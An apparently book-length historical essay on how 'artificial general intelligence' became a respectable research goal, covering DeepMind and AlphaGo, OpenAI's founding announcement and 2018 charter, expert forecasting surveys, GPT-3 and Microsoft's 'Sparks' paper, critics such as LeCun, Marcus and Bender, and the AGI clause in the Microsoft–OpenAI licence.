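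In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Nature, 2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind reported results on 49 Atari games, using the same network design and settings for each. The method reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 games but scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long series of moves before earning any points. The learning method was general, but the team trained a new network for each game, so a network that had mastered Pong could not play anything else.

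Mnih and colleagues called a single algorithm with a wide range of skills "a central goal of general artificial intelligence" and cited Legg and Hutter's paper on universal intelligence. Legg had kept "artificial general intelligence" out of his thesis seven years earlier, but now one of the world's most prestigious journals had published nearly the same phrase, alongside a result that other laboratories could check.

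DeepMind became much more famous in March 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Go has far too many possible games for a computer to search them all, and strong players judge positions largely by intuition. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs of the time, had guessed in 2014 that a machine might need ten more years to beat a top professional. One of AlphaGo's neural networks had learned from human games to propose promising moves, and had then improved by playing against itself. Another estimated who was winning. The program searched ahead only along the lines these networks favoured, so it examined a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

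Hassabis told McDowell's audience that reaching champion level was almost an aside, and that the aim was a method that would carry over to other problems. To some extent it did. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, and Hassabis credits the same general approach with helping AlphaFold predict the shapes of proteins. AlphaGo itself was a narrow system, so it was weak evidence that AGI was near, but it was much better evidence against the belief behind the old stigma, that people who talked about AGI couldn't do first-rate research.

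### The sale to Google

Google had bought DeepMind in January 2014, before the Nature paper and the match in Seoul. At the time, DeepMind had about 75 employees and a preliminary paper covering seven Atari games. Reports of the price ranged from $400 million to $650 million, and Facebook had also been interested. A review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, attributes the founders' decision to sell to Google largely to its promise of computing power.

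Google and DeepMind never published their contract, so its conditions are known only from press reports and the founders. Google reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board, whose members it never named, and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. A 2026 commentary, *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, treats Google's later agreement to let the US Department of War use its models as a breach of the military condition. In a statement that Aguirre quotes, Hassabis said the parties also agreed that DeepMind would keep "pushing forward research into general AI, or sometimes called AGI". If he is right, a large business deal already included a condition about AGI in 2014, though it gave permission to do research and did not treat AGI as an event that would change anyone's rights.

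Some researchers found this embarrassing. One told the technology site Re/code that the ethics board smacked of "self-aggrandizement" and that AI was a long way from needing one. But DeepMind could now offer recruits industry salaries, Google's computers and freedom to publish. By 2016 it employed about 400 people, and its staff costs that year were about $138 million.

### OpenAI's founding announcement

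DeepMind's success gave other people a reason to build a rival. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) begins its history with Elon Musk's birthday party in July 2015, where Musk and Google's Larry Page argued about whether AI endangered humanity. Musk was by then discussing a new laboratory with Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Altman had proposed in an email that June that the laboratory's mission be "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit.

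The public announcement, OpenAI (2015), does not contain the term AGI. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever gave the goal as advancing "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity. They were not hiding the ambition, since they wrote that AI might in the extreme case match people on "virtually every intellectual task" and twice referred to "human-level AI". They made no promise to build it, however. OpenAI would be a leading institution for the time when human-level AI came within reach, which is a more modest position than Altman's email. (The announcement on OpenAI's website today is not quite the original. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced it on the day with the hope that AI would be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", and the last word has since disappeared.)

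The announcement also named respected researchers. Sutskever was a leading researcher in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which had transformed image and speech recognition. The advisers included Yoshua Bengio, one of the technique's pioneers, and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel. Their involvement could give students who worried about what a hiring committee would think a reassurance that the AGI conferences had never been able to offer.

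OpenAI adopted the term soon afterwards. An undated copy of its "About" page, from when it had 60 full-time staff, describes a company "discovering and enacting the path to safe artificial general intelligence". The page called AGI the most significant technology humans would ever create, and gave OpenAI's mission as building it safely and spreading the benefits. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that preserved the page, granted the company $30 million in 2017, which is probably about the page's date. Within roughly two years, OpenAI's stated aim had gone from preparing for human-level AI to building AGI. This happened well before it had a language model that the public had heard of, so DeepMind's example and the founders' own ambitions are more plausible causes than better models.

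### The charter

In April 2018, OpenAI published a charter of about a page that used the term AGI twelve times. It defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said it would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so safely.

OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It said its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first, but humanity cannot sue, so this was closer to a statement of intent. OpenAI also warned that it expected to need substantial resources, and promised to minimise the conflicts of interest they might bring. It turned to Microsoft for those resources in 2019.

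OpenAI committed itself to safety research and said it feared that the late stages of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI said it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

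Companies rarely promise in public to give up, and this promise addressed a real problem, because two laboratories that fear losing will both be tempted to skip tests. But OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was value-aligned and whether the rival's chances had passed 50%, and a laboratory that believes it is the careful one will seldom conclude that a competitor qualifies. The rival would also have to reveal enough about its progress for anyone to estimate the odds. OpenAI has never invoked the promise, and its revised principles of April 2026 leave it out, as index.vn reported in *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

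**Technical leadership.** OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence what happened, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This is hard to reconcile with the previous commitment. A laboratory that must lead puts pressure on the others, which helps create the race it fears. OpenAI could reply that the race would happen anyway and that a careful leader is better than a careless one, but every competitor could make the same argument.

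In 2015, OpenAI said that it would strongly encourage researchers to publish and share any patents with the world. Its "About" page later added that in the long term it would create formal procedures for keeping some technologies private. Under the heading "Cooperative orientation", the charter said that OpenAI would work with other institutions and provide public goods, which at the time included publishing most of its research. It expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future. The charter was the third version of OpenAI's publication policy in under three years, and each was less open than the one before.

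Nine days after the charter appeared, OpenAI told the House of Representatives in written testimony that it aimed to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity (Clark, 2018). It added that much of its current research pushed the frontier "in specific areas", for example with a system that played the video game Dota 2. The press found the goal startling but not disreputable. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described AGI as "either the Holy Grail or Pandora's Box", depending on whom you asked.

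### Other firms and other money

Smaller firms also used the term or a close variant. Vicarious, a California company founded in 2010, said it was developing artificial general intelligence for robots and raised money from Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Marek Rosa, who had made a fortune from video games, put $10 million of it into GoodAI in Prague in 2014 to develop what he called general AI. Goertzel founded SingularityNET, which raised $36 million in about a minute in December 2017 by selling a cryptocurrency token. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2020) counted 72 active projects, up from 45 in the 2017 edition.

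All of these could proceed without a grant panel's approval, but funding alone did not earn them scientific respect. Goertzel was also chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, which made the talking robot Sophia (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Ben Goertzel*, 2020). In January 2018 Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, said that Sophia was to AI as conjuring is to real magic. DeepMind and OpenAI avoided such contempt because they published results that their critics wanted to build on.

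Their money also helped them recruit. OpenAI's tax filings show that it paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016. He told The New York Times that he had turned down offers several times as large, which suggests that the mission partly attracted him, though he may equally have valued his colleagues and the freedom to publish. Most of the billion dollars pledged to OpenAI never arrived. OpenAI said in 2024 that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Even so, few university groups could have raised that much.

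### The objections of Ng and LeCun

Andrew Ng, who had sat on the AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009, was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu in 2015. At a conference that March, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He allowed that Mars might be overcrowded in hundreds of years, but argued that nobody could do anything useful about the problem yet because nobody had landed there. He also thought that talk of killer robots distracted people from the jobs that ordinary automation was about to displace.

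Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. The disagreement depends on whether anyone was trying to build AGI. In 2015 DeepMind said it was, and Ng didn't expect it to succeed. His timescale has held up badly. His argument that safety research couldn't yet be useful was stronger at the time, but it weakened in 2016, when researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere published a list of safety problems they could study on existing systems.

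LeCun objected to the term "AGI" because current technology was nowhere near human intelligence and, he argued, human intelligence is not general anyway. "I actually hate the phrase AGI," he told a panel described in *Artificial general intelligence is a Rorschach Test*. In a 2019 interview, he illustrated the second point with the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If a surgeon could reroute them at random, neighbouring points in a scene would no longer arrive side by side. No information would be lost, but the brain would have great difficulty learning to see, because it is specialised for images in which nearby points are related. If each fibre is either on or off, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible signals and $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ ways of sorting them into two classes. A brain could learn only a vanishingly small share of these classifications.

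LeCun is right that human abilities are specialised, and Goertzel had doubted the word "general" for much the same reason. That doesn't make the goal confused, because most definitions of AGI require the range of abilities that humans have, however specialised, and LeCun himself wanted to build machines with human-level abilities. He also had a practical worry. In 2015 he told IEEE Spectrum that AI had gone through several winters because people claimed things they could not deliver, a lesson his generation had drawn from the years after the Lighthill report.

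### What researchers said when asked privately

Three surveys from these years recorded what researchers expected when they did not have to put their names to it. None asked about "AGI".

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, reported survey answers from four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled senior researchers who had been honoured as fellows of AAAI and published the result in MIT Technology Review as *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity* (2016). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reported a survey sent to everyone who had presented a paper at either of the two main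 machine-learning conferences of 2015.

| Survey | Replies | Asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 | machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human | median date for a 50% chance: 2040 (10%: 2022; 90%: 2075) |
| Etzioni, March 2016 | 80 of 193 | superintelligence, in Bostrom's definition | within 10 years: 0%; 10 to 25 years: 7.5%; more than 25 years: 67.5%; never: 25% |
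| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 | unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% chance by 2061 (10%: 2025) |

Müller and Bostrom's overall figure is weighted towards enthusiasts, since 72 of the 170 replies came from the AGI conferences. The most cited authors, whose median answer was 2050, are a better guide to mainstream opinion, but only 29 of them replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

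Etzioni presented his poll as a rebuttal of Bostrom, but its results are compatible with those of the earlier survey. The most cited authors in that survey thought superintelligence had an even chance of following within thirty years of human-level machines. That puts it at about 2080, and anyone who believed this would have ticked "more than 25 years" on Etzioni's form, an option that covered every date from 2041 on.

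Grace and colleagues had the largest and best-defined sample, but their 50% date of 2061 for machines that could do every task is not precise. When they asked about every *occupation* instead, the date moved to 2138, so wording mattered about as much as in the 2023 forecasts. Respondents from Asia also expected machines that could do every task 44 years sooner than those from North America.

Still, most of the researchers who replied to the surveys did not regard human-level machines as a fantasy, and many expected them within their students' careers. This is good evidence that the taboo did not simply reflect disbelief. Yet few papers at the same conferences mentioned the goal, and Ng could get a laugh by comparing worry about such machines to worry about Mars. The gap between what researchers believed and what they said in public does not prove that they were afraid, since a researcher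 who expects something in 45 years has little reason to discuss it in a paper on image recognition.

Etzioni's fellows were right that superintelligence would not arrive within ten years. Müller and Bostrom's respondents and those of Grace and colleagues gave a 10% chance that machines would meet their surveys' definitions by years that have now passed. No machine did, which was the likely outcome under those forecasts. Forecasts for particular tasks were sometimes too early and sometimes too late. Grace and colleagues' respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, which did not happen. They expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and language models could do that about three years earlier. Their median forecast for proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was around 2060. That question also required the machine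 to choose its own theorems, but the date looks decades too late after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of 2026.

Researchers have also moved their estimates earlier, with the median falling from 2061 to 2047 by the 2023 survey. Legg had already published an earlier date than almost any of them. At the end of 2011, he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and he has kept to that estimate.

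## 2019 to 2024: language models change what researchers will say

In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2, a neural network trained only to predict the next word of text from the web. Its developers found that they could get it to do other tasks by choosing the text it continued. When they pasted in a news article and added "TL;DR:", which people online write before a summary, it wrote a summary. The summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. But nobody had trained the network to summarise, and it could also translate a little and answer some questions.

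DeepMind's Atari method had been general, but it needed a separate network for each game. GPT-2 was a single network that could attempt almost any task people could phrase as text. Grant committees and reviewers still had no agreed scale for progress towards general intelligence, but researchers could now discuss generality without forecasting anything, by giving one program fifty different tasks and reporting the scores.

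### GPT-3

The usual way to make a language model good at a task was fine-tuning, which meant training it further on thousands of labelled examples of that task. People often need only an instruction or a couple of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote that they would like language systems to have "this same fluidity and generality". Their model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion.

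They had a reason to expect size to help. In January 2020 another OpenAI team, led by Jared Kaplan, had reported that prediction error falls smoothly as a model grows:

$$L(N)\approx\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $L$ is the model's average error in predicting the next word, and $N_c$ is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times as many parameters cut the error by about 16%, provided the model also has enough text and computing power. The formula covers only prediction, but Brown and colleagues were betting that skill at other tasks would improve as prediction did.

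OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3 by giving it text containing a description of a task, some worked examples (typically 10 to 100) and a new case to complete. None of its parameters changed, so the same network could both translate French and do arithmetic. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% after one example and 71.2% after many. The last figure was the best result any system had achieved without looking things up. On CoQA, which tests conversation about a passage, it scored 85, up from GPT-2's 55 but still a little behind the best fine-tuned systems. It did badly on ANLI, where the task is to judge whether one statement follows from another. Across 42 tests, bigger models did better on average and gained more from the examples.

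Brown and colleagues had tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug in their filter left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They rescored the tests without the suspect questions, and most results barely changed. They also searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems and found only 17, so memory could not explain why GPT-3 got about 80% of these problems right. They left open whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from the examples it was given or recognising tasks it had seen in training, which matters for any definition of AGI that requires learning new skills.

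The abstract and introduction of the GPT-3 paper do not mention AGI, but some readers soon raised the subject. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in July 2020 that GPT-3 suggested "a potential mindless path" to AGI. Sam Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, said that the hype was "way too much" and that the model still made very silly mistakes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, collected examples of such mistakes. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague typed in their questions. They judged 71 of the 157 answers successful, 70 wrong and 16 flawed. When given a story about someone who mixes grape juice into cranberry juice, GPT-3 wrote that the person drinks it and dies.

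Marcus and Davis meant to deflate the claims, and they showed that GPT-3 was unreliable. But they also treated general intelligence as something to test in an existing program, which sceptics in 2015 had not needed to do. By May 2022 Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, was willing to write on Twitter that "it's all about scale now" and "the game is over". He was responding to criticism of Gato, a DeepMind network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm.

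### What language researchers believed in 2022

That same month, a group based mainly at New York University began asking researchers what they thought about such claims. They surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, and also asked each person to guess what the others would say. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) reported the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*

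The survey was for people who had co-written at least two papers published at the field's main conferences in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 qualified, about 5% of the 6,323 eligible researchers. They were mostly academics (73%), and 41% were professors or senior managers. Americans made up 58% of them but 35% of the field's professional association, and 3% came from China. More than a third had heard about the survey on Twitter.

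Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, on a scale with no neutral point. They then predicted what share of their colleagues would agree, choosing one of five bands such as 40–60%. Michael and colleagues deliberately did not define AGI, because any definition would have put some people off. They told respondents to use the term as they thought the field should. The conference version of the paper, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023), gives the average prediction beside the actual result:

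| Statement, shortened | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI's potential development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
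| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough for any important practical problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
| Ethical considerations can conflict with scientific progress | 59% | 74% |

The predictions matter because a taboo should distort them. If most researchers privately took AGI seriously but kept quiet for fear of looking foolish, each would hear only silence and ridicule and conclude that few colleagues agreed. Actual agreement would then be well above predicted agreement. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it can sustain itself. Michael and colleagues give the example of a junior researcher who avoids an important topic, believing that the field does not value it and that reviewers will reject the work.

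The survey found no such gap on AGI. On average, respondents underestimated by two percentage points how many of them would say it should be a priority, and they predicted exactly how many would call recent models steps towards it. More than half of the respondents took AGI seriously in mid-2022, half a year before ChatGPT, and there was no sign of a hidden majority in the field.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because someone with no idea what colleagues think will guess somewhere near 50%, and the true figures were near 50%. The same habit of guessing near the middle probably explains why respondents underestimated agreement with the statement about the Industrial Revolution, which might otherwise look like a suppressed belief. The statement about ethics and science has nothing to do with AGI, yet it drew almost the same agreement, and respondents underestimated it by almost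 the same amount. The largest error in the survey was an overestimate, whereas a taboo would lead people to underestimate how common a belief is. Because a loud minority had made its view seem common, respondents thought that nearly half of their colleagues believed scaling alone would be enough, when only 17% did.

A subject can also be risky for researchers when they know exactly what their colleagues think of it. If reviewers held the same views as the respondents, a paper sent to three of them would have had about an 80% chance of reaching at least one who did not think AGI should be a priority. Nobody had asked NLP researchers ten years earlier to guess their colleagues' views on AGI, so we cannot tell from the survey whether a gap between guesses and actual views had closed or had never existed.

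Respondents who thought AGI should be a priority were more likely to see recent models as steps towards it (74%, compared with 37% of the rest). But 23% of all respondents thought AI could transform society and did not think AGI should be a priority, so they could discuss very large effects of AI without needing the term.

### Microsoft's "Sparks"

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, fourteen researchers at Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, published a paper of about 150 pages called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Sébastien Bubeck led the group, which had been testing an early version of GPT-4 for months. The group included Eric Horvitz, who had chaired AAAI's sceptical panel of 2008 and 2009.

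Bubeck and colleagues made up their own tasks instead of relying on standard tests, which might all have been in GPT-4's training data. They often combined subjects that rarely appear together, as when they asked for a proof, with every line rhyming, that there are infinitely many primes. They asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid to support the laptop. They also had it draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams. To check that it had not simply copied the code, they deleted the horn, altered the rest of the code and asked GPT-4 to put the horn back, which it did in the right place.

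In a more conventional test, GPT-4 tried 100 programming problems published after the end of its training data. It solved 38% at the first attempt, about the same as human users of the site that published them and twice as many as OpenAI's previous model. But it got sums like 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 right only 58% of the time when it had to answer at once, though nearly always when it could write out the steps. It also planned badly and could not learn from experience. Bubeck and colleagues concluded that it "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. They had apparently toned this down, since a reader found the working title "First Contact With an AGI System" in the paper's source files.

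Critics objected first that outsiders could not check the results. The public GPT-4 had been through further safety training, and Bubeck told an audience at MIT that its drawings of unicorns had got worse during that training. An outsider who failed to reproduce a result could not tell whether the paper was wrong or the model was different. Many of the findings were also single conversations chosen by the researchers, with no success rate. Bubeck and colleagues called their approach "somewhat subjective and informal". Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University quoted this admission to The New York Times and said that big companies were turning the research paper into a public relations pitch.

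OpenAI had published nothing about the contents of GPT-4's training data, so the critics could not rule out memorisation either. Marcus argued that without the training data the paper was a press release dressed as science. Horace He, a software engineer, found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy programming contest problems from before its training cutoff, and none out of ten recent ones. Inventing new tasks reduces the risk of memorisation, but an invented puzzle can still resemble thousands of published ones.

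These are good objections to the paper as science, and it could not have met them without OpenAI's cooperation. They are weaker as reasons to doubt what it says GPT-4 could do. Millions of people were soon using the public version, and most of them saw the same mixture of surprising skill and silly error. The conclusion itself depended on what counts as an early version of AGI. (DeepMind's levels, published that November, put ChatGPT at "Emerging AGI", which is not far from what Bubeck and colleagues had said.)

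The paper probably did more to make the term "artificial general intelligence" acceptable than to advance the science. A corporate laboratory had put the term in a title and applied it to a product, and the researchers kept their standing even though critics attacked the evidence. Within days, an open letter calling for a pause in training larger models cited the paper. That same month, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), from universities and hospitals in the United States and China, published the survey *When Brain-inspired AI Meets AGI*. It repeats, in nearly the same words, the claim that GPT-4 "could be viewed as an early version (albeit incomplete)" of an AGI system. It uses AGI throughout as the ordinary name for the field's goal, and applies the term to research on brain scans, image recognition and computer chips that people had done for years without using it.

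Senior researchers were also changing their minds in public. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop neural networks, told The New York Times in May 2023 that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Because Hinton was admitting a mistake, his account is better evidence than the pioneers' memories of being right too early. In October, Peter Norvig, co-author of the field's standard textbook, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas published an essay called "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". Neither needed a job or a grant, but Nilsson hadn't needed one in 2005 either, and few colleagues had followed him.

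### Counting the word

Scientific American reported in 2024 that the term was appearing more and more often in computer science papers, but gave no figures, and good ones are hard to find. *Forecasting Artificial General Intelligence for Sustainable Development Goals* (2025) counts 2,545 papers published between 2015 and mid-January 2025 with "artificial general intelligence" or a related term in the title or abstract. That is about 250 a year, a tiny part of the literature on AI. The search also covered "strong AI", "human level AI" and several terms for superintelligence, but not the abbreviation "AGI" on its own. The count was only a first step towards finding papers about development goals such as health and clean energy, and it does not show when the term became more common.

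Even a yearly count would need correcting for the growth of research. *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* (Contaldi, 2026) finds that submissions to arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post their papers, have grown by about 9% a year for three decades, doubling every eight years. The number of AI papers has grown even faster since mid-2022.

Conference programmes and job titles give only scattered examples, but they are hard to explain by volume alone. In May 2024 ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, hosted a workshop called "How Far Are We From AGI?" In the 2000s, people who wanted to ask that question had to found their own conference. Shane Legg, who had once kept the term out of his thesis, became Google DeepMind's Chief AGI Scientist in 2023. OpenAI had an "AGI Readiness" team, which it disbanded in October 2024. Amazon put Rohit Prasad, who had run the science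 behind its voice assistant Alexa, in charge of a group named Artificial General Intelligence. That group took over much of Amazon's existing work on language models, so titles like his need careful interpretation.

The word became more common, but most researchers had not adopted the goal. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers, mostly academics in language processing, machine learning and neuroscience, between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% agreed that current language models were intelligent, and only 16.2% said that building intelligent systems was one of their research goals. More than half thought the models lacked reasoning, adaptability and the ability to generalise, the qualities they considered most important to intelligence. Researchers who did want to build intelligent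 systems were more likely to think that such systems already existed, perhaps because they knew the models better or because they hoped it was true.

### The objections that remained

Some researchers still thought the term was a mistake. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that different problems need different abilities, and that these can conflict. Young children's fast-changing brains help them learn quickly but also make them bad at long-term planning. If she is right, "general intelligence" is not a single quantity that a machine could have more of. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, adds that tests of intelligence reflect their time. Schoolchildren now learn calculus and programming, which almost nobody could have done a few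 centuries ago, but they are not necessarily cleverer than their ancestors. A standard such as "a well-educated adult" therefore changes from century to century.

These arguments concern what the word means, so no future model could disprove them. But like LeCun's objection to the word "general", they leave most definitions of AGI intact. The conflict Gopnik describes was also not obvious in GPT-3, whose larger versions were usually better at many tasks at once. Lupyan's point holds, but it means only that a definition should come with a date.

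Melanie Mitchell and others have warned that researchers who call a program's behaviour "understanding" can persuade themselves that it understands. The Scientific American article suggests that people might be slower to treat machines as human, or to fear an apocalypse, if AGI were called something like "advanced complex information processing". Some of the scientists at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop had lobbied for "complex information processing" over "artificial intelligence". Mitchell also notes that the definition of AGI has become easier to meet. When robots kept failing to open doors and do laundry, people dropped physical work from it, and AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

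Marcus accepted the word "AGI" but disputed the predicted dates. In May 2022, after Elon Musk said he would be surprised not to see AGI by 2029, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it and proposed five tests. A machine would have to follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form a computer can check. Musk would win if AI passed three of them. This was a fair way to argue, because Marcus specified in advance what would prove him wrong. The last test looked remote in 2022, but by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra was formalising the proof of a famous open problem. The kitchen test still needs a capable robot, though most current definitions of AGI don't require a system to pass it. The claim that AGI was nowhere near now looks wrong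 under almost any definition that excludes physical work.

Other critics thought the method could never work. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It has never seen land, but it learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. When the other is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus cannot help because it does not know what a stick is. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. NLP researchers were divided, and 51% of those in the 2022 survey thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

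The octopus argument can be read as a prediction that systems trained only on text will fail in new situations. Later models have largely refuted that prediction, although many of them also learned from images and from trial and error, so they no longer test the text-only case. The argument can also be read as a claim that good performance is not understanding. Later models do not refute that claim, but it is not an objection to AGI as most definitions describe it, because they require only performance.

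Marcus's version concerned reliability. He argued that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and become erratic elsewhere, and that more data widens the range of cases they handle without making them reliable outside it. He wanted to combine them with systems that follow explicit rules. In March 2022 he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and GPT-4 appeared a year later, so he was wrong about the near future. He has a better case for his remedy, since models now write out long chains of steps before answering, run their own code and submit proofs to rule-based checkers of the kind he wanted. But the part that finds the proof is still a neural network, and scaling improved it much more than he expected.

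The dispute over memorisation is mostly over, at least for the best models, because a system cannot have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, or the rules of a game invented to be unlike any other. Mitchell's argument about exams has held up better. She argued that a person who passes the bar exam can probably do many other things that lawyers do, but that a machine with the same score may not be able to, because its abilities need not go together the way ours do. Astra scored far higher on research-level mathematics than on AutomationBench's professional tasks, yet few people who could solve those mathematics problems would find routine office work harder.

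## 2019 to 2026: contracts that depended on AGI

In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft (2019) said the partnership would "deliver on the promise of artificial general intelligence". Microsoft also received a licence to OpenAI's technology, but it did not cover AGI. Until April 2026, some of Microsoft's rights therefore depended on a term whose definition researchers disagreed about.

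The two companies announced some of the terms but kept the contracts confidential. Journalists reported other terms from leaked documents, and several more became public as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The announcements and court exhibits are the most reliable sources. The most famous term, a test of about $100 billion in profits, comes from a report in The Information, a technology news site.

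### The 2019 licence

In the announcement, OpenAI (2019), Greg Brockman explained that OpenAI needed a great deal of money for computing power. Building a product was the obvious way to get it but would have changed the company's focus, so OpenAI would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology", and that licensing was meant to pay for building AGI.

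The 36-page contract became public only in 2026, as a trial exhibit. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, it used the definition in OpenAI's charter, a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The vagueness of "most" mattered little in the charter, but in the contract it meant that the two companies could examine the same system and disagree about who had the right to sell it.

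In the announcement, Brockman described AGI differently, as a system that would master a field to the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one human, like a combination of Curie, Turing and Bach. A system could outperform people at most paid work, much of which is routine, and still fall well short of that. Only the contract's wording had legal force, but the mismatch suggests that even the people closest to the deal had no fixed idea of the event it depended on.

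OpenAI's board had the power to decide whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI had set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money from investors, but the original nonprofit's board still controlled it, and Microsoft had no seat on that board. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk case, reports that Microsoft would have lost access to future models if the board had declared AGI.

Accounts differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison describes the clause as making Microsoft's commercial rights "null and void", which sounds as if Microsoft would have lost everything. The phrase "pre-AGI technologies" and GeekWire's account both fit a narrower reading, in which Microsoft would have kept the models it already had. The narrower loss would still have been serious,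 because a language model can become outdated within a year or two.

### Why OpenAI excluded AGI

OpenAI had promised in its charter to avoid uses of AGI that would concentrate power. If a machine can do most economically valuable work, a company with exclusive rights to it could collect much of the income that now goes to people for doing that work. Ordinary software licences don't carry this risk. OpenAI wanted a nonprofit with a duty to humanity, rather than an investor, to control AGI once it was built.

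OpenAI restricted Microsoft's control through the licence and also capped what investors could earn. Microsoft could receive at most $20 billion on its first $1 billion, according to *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, a compilation of findings from the court filings. Willison quotes a joking 2023 scenario by the financial columnist Matt Levine in which OpenAI builds a benign superintelligence, pays its investors their capped return and says "bye". This is more or less how the arrangement was supposed to work.

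In a July 2019 email that GeekWire found in the filings, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

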